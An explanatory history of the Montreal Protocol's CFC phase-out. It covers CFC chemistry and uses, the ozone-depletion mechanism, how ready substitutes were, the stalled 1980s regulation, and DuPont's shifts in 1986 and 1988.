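# The Montreal Protocol: Phasing Out CFCs Before Substitutes Were Commercially Proven

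## What CFCs did, and what a replacement had to match

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty under which governments ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone at that height absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the treaty with halting 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The paper is an insider account, since Andersen co-chaired the treaty's technology panel.

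When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, chemists could already name likely substitutes for most uses of CFCs. But for some of the largest uses, no firm had finished testing those substitutes, made them in bulk or found customers willing to pay for them. The treaty set dates for cuts anyway. Whether it can serve as a model for other agreements, including international commitments on artificial intelligence made while safety methods are immature, depends a good deal on what exactly was missing. That was mostly a matter of chemistry and of how CFCs were used in refrigerators, foam production and circuit board manufacturing.

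### A chemical for almost everything

A CFC contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The two produced in the largest amounts were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂), each with one carbon atom bonded to four chlorine or fluorine atoms.

CFCs were developed as safer refrigerants. Household refrigerators of the 1920s used sulfur dioxide, ammonia, methyl formate or methyl chloride, all of them toxic and most of them flammable. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) reproduces a 1922 advertisement that called propane, which is also flammable, the "odorless safety refrigerant". Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors (then the parent of the refrigerator maker Frigidaire), asked the chemist Thomas Midgley for a stable, nontoxic and nonflammable compound that boiled between 0 and −40 °C. Midgley and two colleagues went through the periodic table and eliminated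 the elements whose compounds were not volatile, not stable or too toxic, which left eight. Combinations of carbon, chlorine and fluorine looked best, and CFC-12 went into commercial production in 1931.

CFCs had the properties Kettering wanted because of their molecular structure. Carbon holds chlorine and fluorine tightly, so the molecule does not corrode metal or break down in a sealed machine. It has no hydrogen, which leaves little to burn. Because it reacts with so little, it also does little harm to someone who breathes a small leak. CFCs were also cheap, since manufacturers could make CFC-11 and CFC-12 from two bulk chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. Andersen and colleagues give a price of $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in 1987.

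Industry found other uses for a cheap, inert, easily vaporised fluid. The table below shows these uses in 1986, the last full year before the treaty. It combines production figures from *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, compiled by the industry-funded research programme AFEAS, with three 2002 sales tables from the website of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC): *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category*, *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-113 Sales by End-Use Category*. The shares are calculated from those figures.

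| Use in 1986 | What the CFC did | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foams | Expanded the plastic; in insulation, stayed in the bubbles | 253,000 | 26% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Carried heat from the cold side to the warm side | 224,000 | 23% |
| Aerosols | Pushed the product out of the can | 224,000 | 23% |
| CFC-113, mainly cleaning | Dissolved grease and solder residue | 197,000 | 20% |
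| Other uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Various | 47,000 | 5% |
| CFC-114 and CFC-115, all uses | Various, including refrigeration | 31,000 | 3% |
| All five CFCs | | 976,000 | 100% |

These uses place very different demands on a substitute. An aerosol propellant only has to push the product out of the can, which hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide or compressed air can do. Pump sprays and roll-on sticks can also replace aerosols, and are called not-in-kind alternatives because they avoid CFC-like chemicals altogether. Aerosols accounted for 58% of all CFC-11 and CFC-12 use in 1976 and 30% in 1986.

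A refrigerant must withstand harder use. It absorbs heat by boiling inside the cold part of the machine. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it condenses on the warm side and releases the heat, and the liquid flows back to repeat the cycle. The same charge of fluid may circulate for years in a household kitchen, in contact with oil, seals and motor windings. Engineers size the compressor and pipes for the pressures of one particular fluid, so owners and manufacturers hoped for a drop-in substitute, a chemical that existing equipment could use with little or no modification.

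In foam, CFCs served as blowing agents. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a blowing agent propels the liquid plastic resin and, in insulating foam, also works as part of the insulation. A substitute that made good bubbles but conducted more heat would therefore make a refrigerator wall insulate less well.

Cleaning was the fastest-growing major use of CFCs. Electronics makers used CFC-113 to wash soldering flux off circuit boards and components. According to GRID-Arendal's *CFC end uses in the us in 1987*, ozone-depleting solvents cleaned the metal parts of almost all electronic devices. Sales of CFC-113 rose by 90% between 1980 and 1986. A substitute had to clean well without damaging the parts, but it did not need to be a gas or chemically similar to CFCs.

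### How CFCs destroy ozone

The stability that made CFCs useful is also what makes them dangerous. Rain does not wash them out and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them. The review *Repurposing of F-gases* describes the cycle that follows. For CFC-12 the steps are:

1. Ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule: CCl₂F₂ + light → CClF₂ + Cl
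2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After the third step, the chlorine atom is free to react with another ozone molecule. It acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a less reactive compound.

Compounds differ in how much ozone they destroy. The usual measure is ozone-depletion potential (ODP), the ozone loss that a kilogram of a substance causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, which has an ODP of 1 by definition. Regulators can add different chemicals together by multiplying the tonnage of each by its ODP. For example, the Danish EPA's *Ozone depleting substances and the greenhouse gases HFCs, PFCs and SF6* counts Denmark's 469 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1987 as 375.2 weighted tonnes, which implies an ODP of 0.8,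 and its 83 tonnes of CFC-115 as 49.8, which implies an ODP of 0.6.

CFCs last for decades in the air, so the damage depends much more on the accumulated stock than on any one year's output. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that nearly all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever made was still in the atmosphere. They were interested in CFCs as tracers of air movement and, McLinden and Huber note, saw "no conceivable hazard" in them. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about ozone. Manufacturers produced about 7.5 million tonnes of the two compounds from 1931 to 1974, according to AFEAS figures. They produced another 9.0 million from 1975 to 1987, so more than half of all production up to the year of the treaty came after the warning.

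Stopping CFC production does not quickly restore the ozone layer. Foam and old refrigerators keep leaking CFCs, and those already in the air remain until sunlight breaks them down. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since declined by only about a third, relative to their levels before the ozone hole (the seasonal thinning of ozone over Antarctica). The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. The main argument against waiting for a perfect substitute is that each year of delay adds more CFCs that later generations cannot remove.

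### Trading chlorine for hydrogen

The obvious way to make a CFC less harmful is to replace some of its chlorine with hydrogen. This change is easy to follow in the compound's number, where the last digit is the number of fluorine atoms and the digit before it is the number of hydrogen atoms plus one.

| Compound | Formula | Chlorine atoms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CCl₂F₂ | 2 | Non-flammable, low in toxicity, destroys ozone |
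| HCFC-22 | CHClF₂ | 1 | Non-flammable, destroys much less ozone |
| HFC-32 | CH₂F₂ | 0 | Harmless to ozone, but flammable |

HCFC-22 is a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC). Reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere react with its hydrogen, so most of the compound breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. The treaty's later annexes give it an ODP of 0.055, roughly a twentieth of CFC-11's. HFC-32 is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). It contains no chlorine, so it cannot start the cycle above, but HFCs are often strong greenhouse gases.

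HCFC-22 boils at about −41 °C and HFC-32 at about −52 °C, compared with about −30 °C for CFC-12. Their lower boiling points mean higher pressure in the machine, so neither can replace CFC-12 in a refrigerator built for it without modification.

Mark McLinden and David Didion of the US National Bureau of Standards mapped these trade-offs in *Quest for Alternatives* (1987), published three months after the treaty. McLinden later summarised the study with Huber, so that summary is not an independent account. The study arranged the variants of methane and ethane in triangles, with the plain hydrocarbon at the top and more chlorine or fluorine further down. Compounds with a lot of hydrogen burn, those with a lot of chlorine tend to be toxic, and those with no hydrogen last too long in the air. The acceptable compounds sat in the middle, and most of them still contained some chlorine. Once governments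 decided to phase out HCFCs as well, HFC-134a and HFC-125 were the only workable fluids left that were non-flammable, low in toxicity and harmless to ozone.

McLinden and Didion also screened 860 industrial chemicals against simple thermal criteria. Fifty-one passed, and 49 of those consisted only of the eight elements Midgley had settled on some sixty years before, so an undiscovered, unrelated family of refrigerants seemed unlikely. Some older refrigerants still worked. Ammonia had never left industrial cold stores, and propane cools well. But CFCs had changed what counted as acceptable. Once refrigerants existed that neither burned nor poisoned people, safety codes made those properties compulsory for many buildings. CFC-12 had only needed to be safer than sulfur dioxide, but a replacement in 1987 had to be as safe as CFC-12.

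### Four stages of readiness

Arguments about whether substitutes "existed" in 1987 often go wrong because the word can refer to any of four stages. A substitute is *identified* when chemists know the compound or process and have reason to think it would do the job. It is *tested for safety* when toxicologists and others have established how it affects people and the environment in its intended use. It is *manufactured at scale* when plants can supply the market, and *sold at an accepted price* when users buy it and find that it works in their product. A substitute that has passed all four stages is commercially proven.

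HCFC-22 had met all four requirements in air conditioning. It went on sale in 1936, and by 1987 virtually all air conditioners used it. AFEAS records production of 173,304 tonnes that year. According to UNFCCC's *HCFC-22 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), 94% of 1987 sales were in the category that covers refrigeration, heat pumps and air conditioning. These figures don't support the claim in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) that toxicity severely limited HCFC-22's uses outside foams.

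HCFC-22's success there did not carry over to every other use. Household refrigerators still used CFC-12, and American regulators approved HCFC-22 for fast-food and grocery foam only in 1988. A compound can be fully proven in one product without being qualified for another.

HFC-134a, the leading candidate to replace CFC-12 in car air conditioners, was at the first stage. According to McLinden and Huber, it appeared in the chemical literature in 1936 and in a patent as a possible refrigerant in 1959, and a refrigerant manufacturer named it as a possible CFC replacement in 1977. But Dugoua points out that although chemists had known of compounds of this kind for decades, researchers still had to determine their toxicity, their environmental effects and even some of their basic thermodynamic properties. The AFEAS table shows no production of HFC-134a until 1990, when output was 189 tonnes,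 compared with 424,726 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1987.

The price of the new chemicals was still a guess in 1987, when an expert team convened by the EPA estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. Given the CFC prices above, that suggests roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram. Buyers had no reason to pay that much while CFCs were legal, because the benefit went to the ozone layer rather than to the refrigerator's owner. A substitute like this may not reach the fourth stage until a government restricts the product it is meant to replace.

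A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that existing commercial technology cannot yet meet, set so that firms will develop technology that can. A ban on CFC-12 in new cars in 1987 would have been such a rule. If HFC-134a had then failed its toxicity tests, car makers would have had to use a flammable refrigerant, sell cars without air conditioning or ask for an exemption. The 1978 American ban on most CFC aerosols was not technology-forcing, because pump sprays and other propellants were already on sale.

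Dugoua describes the cost of cutting CFCs, as it looked in 1987, as a curve that starts low and flat and then steepens. Firms could make the first reductions by recycling, plugging leaks and using substitutes already on the market. How much a limit on total CFC output forces firms to develop new technology therefore depends on how deep the cut is and how soon it affects uses for which the best candidate substitute is still in the laboratory.

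## 1974 to 1985: the first search for substitutes and why it stopped

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in *Nature*. It was based on theory, since nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. Scientists expected noticeable losses only around the middle of the twenty-first century, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

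The paper drew little response at first. At an American Chemical Society meeting later that year, Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. That November, an environmental group petitioned for an immediate federal ban on CFC spray cans, according to *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), a note in the law reporter ELR.

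DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, had the most to lose because it owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company told members of Congress and regulators they could safely wait two or three years while scientists tested the theory. DuPont joined other chemical firms in putting about $3–5 million into academic research, and its officials promised to stop making the chemicals "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

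DuPont repeated the promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company. As quoted, the pledge had no date, did not define a significant threat and named nobody to judge the evidence, so in practice DuPont would decide when the condition had been met.

The company also warned about the economy. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year and employed more than 200,000 Americans. Those figures covered everything that depended on CFCs, not the cost of any particular rule.

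### Why aerosols went first

Companies began removing CFCs from aerosols before the federal government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would phase out CFC propellants. Other consumer brands followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required warning labels. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC releases from aerosols fell 41% before any federal limit took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

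In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978 and stop making the sprays two months later. The agencies exempted some medical inhalers, electrical cleaning sprays, aircraft maintenance products and insecticides, among others. The EPA told consumers that they might not notice a difference, because many producers had already moved to other propellants or mechanical pumps.

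That is why this ban required so little research. Dugoua describes it and similar moves abroad as essentially costless, and finds no rise in patents on the leading CFC substitutes before 1987. Aerosol makers didn't need a short-term replacement from DuPont, but the company wanted to sell them a less harmful chemical. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the market and the regulators moved too quickly for this to happen, and a company spokesman complained that the schedule left DuPont without a short-term replacement.

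The loss of the aerosol market also made it harder for any future substitute to compete on price. American producers now had excess capacity, and CFCs stayed cheap, with prices roughly constant in real terms for more than a decade. Meanwhile, European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20% of the global market.

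The agencies had intended to go further. When they proposed the ban in 1977, the CPSC, the federal consumer safety regulator, announced that the ban would remove about 60% of American CFC emissions and that rules for the other 40% would follow in 1978. In October 1978 the EPA expected to decide on the remaining uses "sometime next year", but it published only a preliminary notice, in October 1980.

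### What DuPont's chemists found

Meanwhile, DuPont was looking for replacements for the harder uses. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending on substitutes research at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. He cites trade magazines from 1988 and 1989, so the figure is retrospective and probably reliable only to an order of magnitude, but it still suggests a serious programme.

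By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several candidate substitutes, but according to Maxwell and Briscoe, all proved too toxic or too costly. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped Congress and the EPA draft, also raised the cost of evaluating candidates by requiring companies to pay for extensive testing of any new chemical before they sold it.

The most important candidate was HFC-134a. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, DuPont identified it as a replacement in 1976 and patented a manufacturing process in 1980. The article uses these dates to argue that technology came first and made regulation possible.

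The dates do show that the treaty's negotiators had earlier work on substitutes to build on. But a patented process still has to be developed for use in a factory, and HFC-134a did not go into production until 1990. The same article quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg, because substitutes depended on regulation and many people thought regulation depended on the promise of substitutes. In the early 1980s that promise existed, but neither regulation nor substitutes followed.

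### The rule that might have changed the price

On 7 October 1980 the EPA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a document in which an American agency sets out what it is considering and invites comment. The law professor Robert Rabin, who had been a fellow at the agency in 1979–80 and favoured the proposal, explains the reasoning behind it in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981).

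The EPA relied on a 1979 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the ozone layer would eventually shrink by 16.5%, plus or minus 11.5 percentage points, if the world kept releasing CFCs at the 1977 rate. Half of that loss would occur within 35 years. But releases were growing by about 7% a year, and the Academy estimated a 75% chance that the eventual loss would exceed 30% if that growth continued.

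The EPA considered waiting, freezing production, or making deep cuts. It rejected waiting because other governments would take inaction as a sign that the United States was not really concerned. It rejected deep cuts because the country accounted for only about a third of world emissions. The EPA calculated that a 70% American cut with no action elsewhere would reduce the eventual ozone loss only from 32% to 26%. So it proposed to freeze production at current levels and to go further when other producing countries did.

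To enforce the freeze, the EPA leaned towards marketable permits. It would issue a fixed number, measured by chlorine content, and let CFC users trade them. A foam maker who could switch cheaply would sell permits to a refrigerator maker who could not. CFCs would then cost every buyer more, and the CFCs with the most chlorine would cost the most.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated for the EPA what a cap on CFC production would cost. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981) put the cost at $275–342 million, with up to 2,000 layoffs, which was small compared with the totals DuPont had quoted in 1975. But the researchers also expected CFC-using firms and their customers to lose up to 12 times as much in transfers, money that would pass to others in the economy as CFCs became scarce. These users therefore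 had good reason to oppose a cap, even though the country as a whole would lose little.

Another RAND study suggests that the freeze would have forced very little new chemistry at first. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole et al., 1982) examined about 100 ways to reduce emissions from uses other than aerosols. Nine looked practical without serious national economic effects, and together they could cut emissions by about a third. At 7% annual growth, emissions would return to their starting level about six years after such a cut. On these rough figures, a freeze in the early 1980s would have begun to constrain the uses where emissions were harder to cut late in the decade.

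Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that holding production at 1980 levels would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%, depending on the compound. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. If both forecasts were roughly right, such a cap would have made substitutes cheaper than CFCs.

### The proposal stalls and the research ends

In 1980 DuPont and other major producers and users of CFCs founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association, to resist the EPA's proposal. The industry argued mainly that regulators should wait until someone had measured significant ozone loss. Rabin replied that emissions might already have passed the level of tolerable risk by the time instruments could detect the loss.

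Then the scientific estimates of ozone loss fell. Rabin notes that new data on reaction rates, presented in Brussels in January 1981, pointed to an eventual loss of about 10% rather than 16.5%. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the Academy's figures had fallen to 2–4% by 1982 and 1983. Scientists made these revisions in good faith, and the lower estimates made CFCs look less urgent even to people with no stake in the industry. But the models did not predict the ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985.

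The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for more regulation. Dugoua credits American industry with blocking the EPA's proposal, while Maxwell and Briscoe think the Alliance was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once spray cans no longer contained CFCs. Both may be partly right, since a government already opposed to new rules would have needed little persuading. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists nothing between the aerosol ban of March 1978 and the signing of the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

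Manufacturers ended their research on substitutes around 1981. Richard Heckert, a senior vice-president of DuPont in the 1970s, later gave the company's explanation that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

Heckert was right about the price, but price alone doesn't explain why DuPont stopped when it did. The company had paid for the research through the late 1970s, when CFCs were already known to be cheap. By 1981 it had new reasons to stop, because its chemists had learned that their candidates were toxic or expensive, and a rule that would make CFCs scarce had become less likely.

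The second reason probably mattered more. DuPont revived the programme in 1986, when regulation again looked likely, even though it still expected substitutes to cost several times as much as CFCs. This fits the view that firms will leave a promising chemical undeveloped if they expect no rule to create a market for it, though one company's history can't settle the question.

### What earlier action could have achieved

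By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the decline that followed the American aerosol ban. Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the whole world had started replacing CFCs in 1975. The colleagues included two people who had been close to the events, Andersen of the treaty's technology panel and Mack McFarland, whom DuPont hired as an atmospheric scientist in the early 1980s.

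The paper starts with actual production, breaks it down by use, and subtracts the share considered replaceable. It then estimates how quickly the remaining CFCs would leak out of products and how much chlorine would reach the stratosphere. It leaves out HFC-134a because nobody was producing it commercially. The table lists the paper's main assumptions and the evidence given for each.

| Use | Assumed change | Evidence that it was possible |
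|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 97% less CFC-11 and CFC-12 from 1975 | North America had removed CFCs from most sprays by 1978 |
| Insulating foam | 50% less from 1975 | German manufacturers announced a method in December 1989 |
| Servicing and leaks | 25% less production from 1975 | American firms announced recycling equipment for car air conditioners in January 1989 |
| Refrigerants | HCFC-22 replaces 20% from 1980 | HCFC-22 was already in production |
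| Cleaning with CFC-113 | Ends in 1975 | AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a cleaner in January 1988 that could replace half |

In this scenario, the peak amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine is about 20% lower over the mid-latitudes and 30% lower over the poles. The ozone layer recovers about 20 years sooner in the mid-latitudes, and the ozone hole closes about 25 years sooner. A smaller, shallower hole still forms because too much CFC was already in the air or in equipment by 1975.

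The aerosol assumption is well founded. Aerosols were also the largest use at the time, so much of the calculated benefit probably comes from products that people could already buy. The least believable assumption is that all use of CFC-113 could have stopped in 1975, because even the 1988 cleaner could replace only half of it. This hardly affects the result, since changes to CFC-113 made no visible difference to stratospheric chlorine in the paper's calculations. The assumptions about foam and servicing matter more and are less certain, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its exact size.

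Willi and colleagues say they are not criticising the governments of the time, which faced scientific uncertainty and had no credible estimate of the costs. Several of the options they call feasible were announced in 1988 or later, after the treaty. These announcements are good evidence that firms could move fast once a rule was coming, but weaker evidence that the same products were within reach in 1975. AT&T and Bell Laboratories, anticipating the treaty, found their cleaner, made from a plant extract, after one year of research. Someone might well have done the same research a decade earlier, but no American rule then restricted CFC-113 as a cleaner, so electronics makers had little reason to pay for it.

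## 1986 to 1988: why DuPont moved from opposition to support

DuPont changed its position on CFCs twice. In September 1986, after more than a decade of urging regulators to wait, it backed an international limit on CFC emissions. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it promised to stop making CFCs. Between these decisions, DuPont continued to say that production cuts were unnecessary, so the two changes may need different explanations.

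### The 1986 decision to back a limit

DuPont had justified waiting partly by arguing that world CFC production was not growing. By the mid-1980s, production was growing. DuPont's scientists could follow the change closely because the company had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production.

In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it, but political pressure grew before they had an answer. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up.

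That June, DuPont's Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland began a systematic review of the science. Steed was a chemical physicist and the Freon division's environmental manager, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the pair used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, and also assumed that CFC production would rise. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. Steed and McFarland concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

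Before announcing this, DuPont worked to persuade its customers through the industry's trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and waited for the Alliance to declare its support for a limit in September 1986. DuPont then circulated a statement, dated 26 September, by Joseph Glas, director of its Freon division.

Glas wrote that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard to health or the environment". But scientists could not specify a safe long-term growth rate, and all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions reached three to five times their current level. He concluded that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent. DuPont would support a protocol to do so under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 framework treaty that committed countries to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs.

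Glas proposed no figure for the limit on CFCs and no cuts, but he conceded more on substitutes. He wrote that DuPont's earlier research had found several compounds that met environmental safety criteria and suited some uses of CFCs, but that neither the market nor regulators had given firms a reason to commercialise them. With the right incentives, substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years, the time needed for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this greatly strengthened the case for ending CFC production, and the EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years.

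### The 1988 decision to stop production

DuPont supported the treaty that governments signed in September 1987 but did not accept the reason for its cuts. DuPont spokeswoman Cathy Forte said the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

The evidence against CFCs was growing quickly by then. On 16 September 1987, the day the Protocol was signed, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole. Readings published in the trade magazine C&EN (1988) show that as the plane entered the hole, ozone fell sharply and chlorine monoxide, which chlorine forms as it destroys ozone, rose to about 500 times its normal concentration. A scientific conference confirmed the expedition's findings in November, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

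On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, challenged DuPont to honour its 1970s pledge to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health. Richard Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, refused on 4 March. He repeated the pledge but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* gives a longer extract, in which Heckert added that there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

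Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. Those losses were larger than scientists had expected. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the panel published its findings, he and Steed told the director of the Freon division that DuPont should curtail production, and that restoring the ozone layer would require ending nearly all of it. Senior management accepted their advice in less than a week. On 24 March, 20 days after his refusal, Heckert wrote to the senators again and promised "an orderly transition to the total phase-out".

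Heckert gave no end date. Steed said that substitutes for refrigeration might be available within five years, and by August DuPont was aiming to eliminate CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. DuPont now also considered the treaty too weak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont projected that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the treaty, even if countries made its cuts in five years instead of ten.

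Historians disagree about whether DuPont's decision in 1986 or its decision in 1988 mattered more. Reinhardt's Harvard Business School case study (1989) treats March 1988 as the turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already chosen its course in 1986, when it revived its research, and that the later announcement only sped up the change. The revived research shows that DuPont was preparing for restrictions, but it did not commit the company to anything, because DuPont could still sell CFCs if governments failed to restrict them. Heckert's letter of 4 March suggests that DuPont's leaders meant to keep that choice open.

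### What DuPont stood to lose and gain

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, but its CFC sales came to only about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of the company's revenue. In the early 1980s the business made an after-tax operating profit of only about 3% of sales. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts.

Substitutes might be more profitable than CFCs. They required complicated manufacturing processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer firms could make them and those firms could earn higher margins. DuPont also expected little resistance to higher prices, since the refrigerant is only a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

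Maxwell and Briscoe say the substitutes were projected to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, while Forte told reporters in September 1987 that they would cost 2 to 5 times as much as CFCs. The difference matters because DuPont expected to sell smaller quantities, as some customers recycled their CFCs or switched to other products. If it sold half as much, its revenue would grow to two and a half times its previous level at five times the price, but would stay the same at twice the price, even though each kilogram would cost more to make.

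The substitutes could also fail. HFC-134a still had to pass safety tests that DuPont expected to take at least five years. DuPont had recently found that a promising replacement for its electronics solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. "There aren't any guarantees," Steed said in the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. If HFC-134a failed as well, DuPont might lose the market to a rival's compound.

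DuPont's research budget grew fastest after the treaty. Forte said in September 1987 that the company had spent $15 million looking for alternatives. Falkner reports that it committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Forte's figure is hard to reconcile with the $70 million that Falkner gives for the late 1970s. Forte may have been counting only the revived programme, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, DuPont spent heavily once a treaty made a market for substitutes likely.

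### Whether new science explains the decisions

DuPont said it changed its position because of the science. Heckert later said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act".

The new information in 1986 was mostly about production. Steed and McFarland used models much like the existing ones, and the results looked worse because CFC output was rising again. Glas's statement does not mention the ozone hole, and it cites measurements that showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years. Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* reports that a company spokesman gave a different account later that year, attributing the new position to recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone and to the discovery of a 40% seasonal drop in ozone over the South Pole. Glas's statement is probably the better guide to the company's reasoning, since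 it matches the internal review. The hole may have influenced DuPont mainly by alarming the public and the EPA.

The science explains the timing of the 1988 decision much better. Heckert had relied on the lack of any measure of CFCs' effect on the ozone layer. The Ozone Trends Panel then reported losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere and concluded that CFCs were probably responsible. DuPont's pledge had named a threat to health, and ozone loss over populated areas was much closer to such a threat than loss over Antarctica.

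In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas drew on more than 35 interviews and gave scientists much of the credit. He argued that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers with shared views about the problem, influenced DuPont and through it other firms and governments. McFarland's role supports this, because he helped review the evidence for NASA and then advised DuPont, his employer, on how to respond.

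Falkner is less convinced, pointing out that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not call for any particular policy. DuPont could have defended the treaty's cuts as a reasonable precaution, as most industries that used CFCs continued to do. Every producer could read the same report, but most took months or years longer to act on it. The findings therefore explain the timing of DuPont's move in March 1988 better than they explain why DuPont acted before most other producers.

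The evidence from Antarctica also weakens Heckert's claim that the company did not hesitate. Scientists had tied chlorine to the ozone hole months before he refused the senators. McFarland probably also knew by 4 March what the panel was likely to conclude, although he may not have been free to tell his chairman before it published.

Dwight Bedsole of DuPont testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that money was irrelevant. DuPont had been studying substitutes since 1986, and CFCs made up only a small part of its business.

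### The threat of a law that bound only Americans

DuPont remembered that American producers had lost their aerosol market after 1978 while European firms kept theirs. In 1986 Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. An international limit would also bind DuPont's competitors. Glas wrote that only international cooperation would be effective, and he wanted any further American rules to be consistent with international agreements.

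This is the best explanation of the 1986 decision because it accounts for the timing and the content. DuPont acted within months of the EPA's talk of an 85% cut, and it proposed the mildest measure that might satisfy regulators, applied to everyone. It also made its support for the treaty conditional on assurances from American officials that the terms would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

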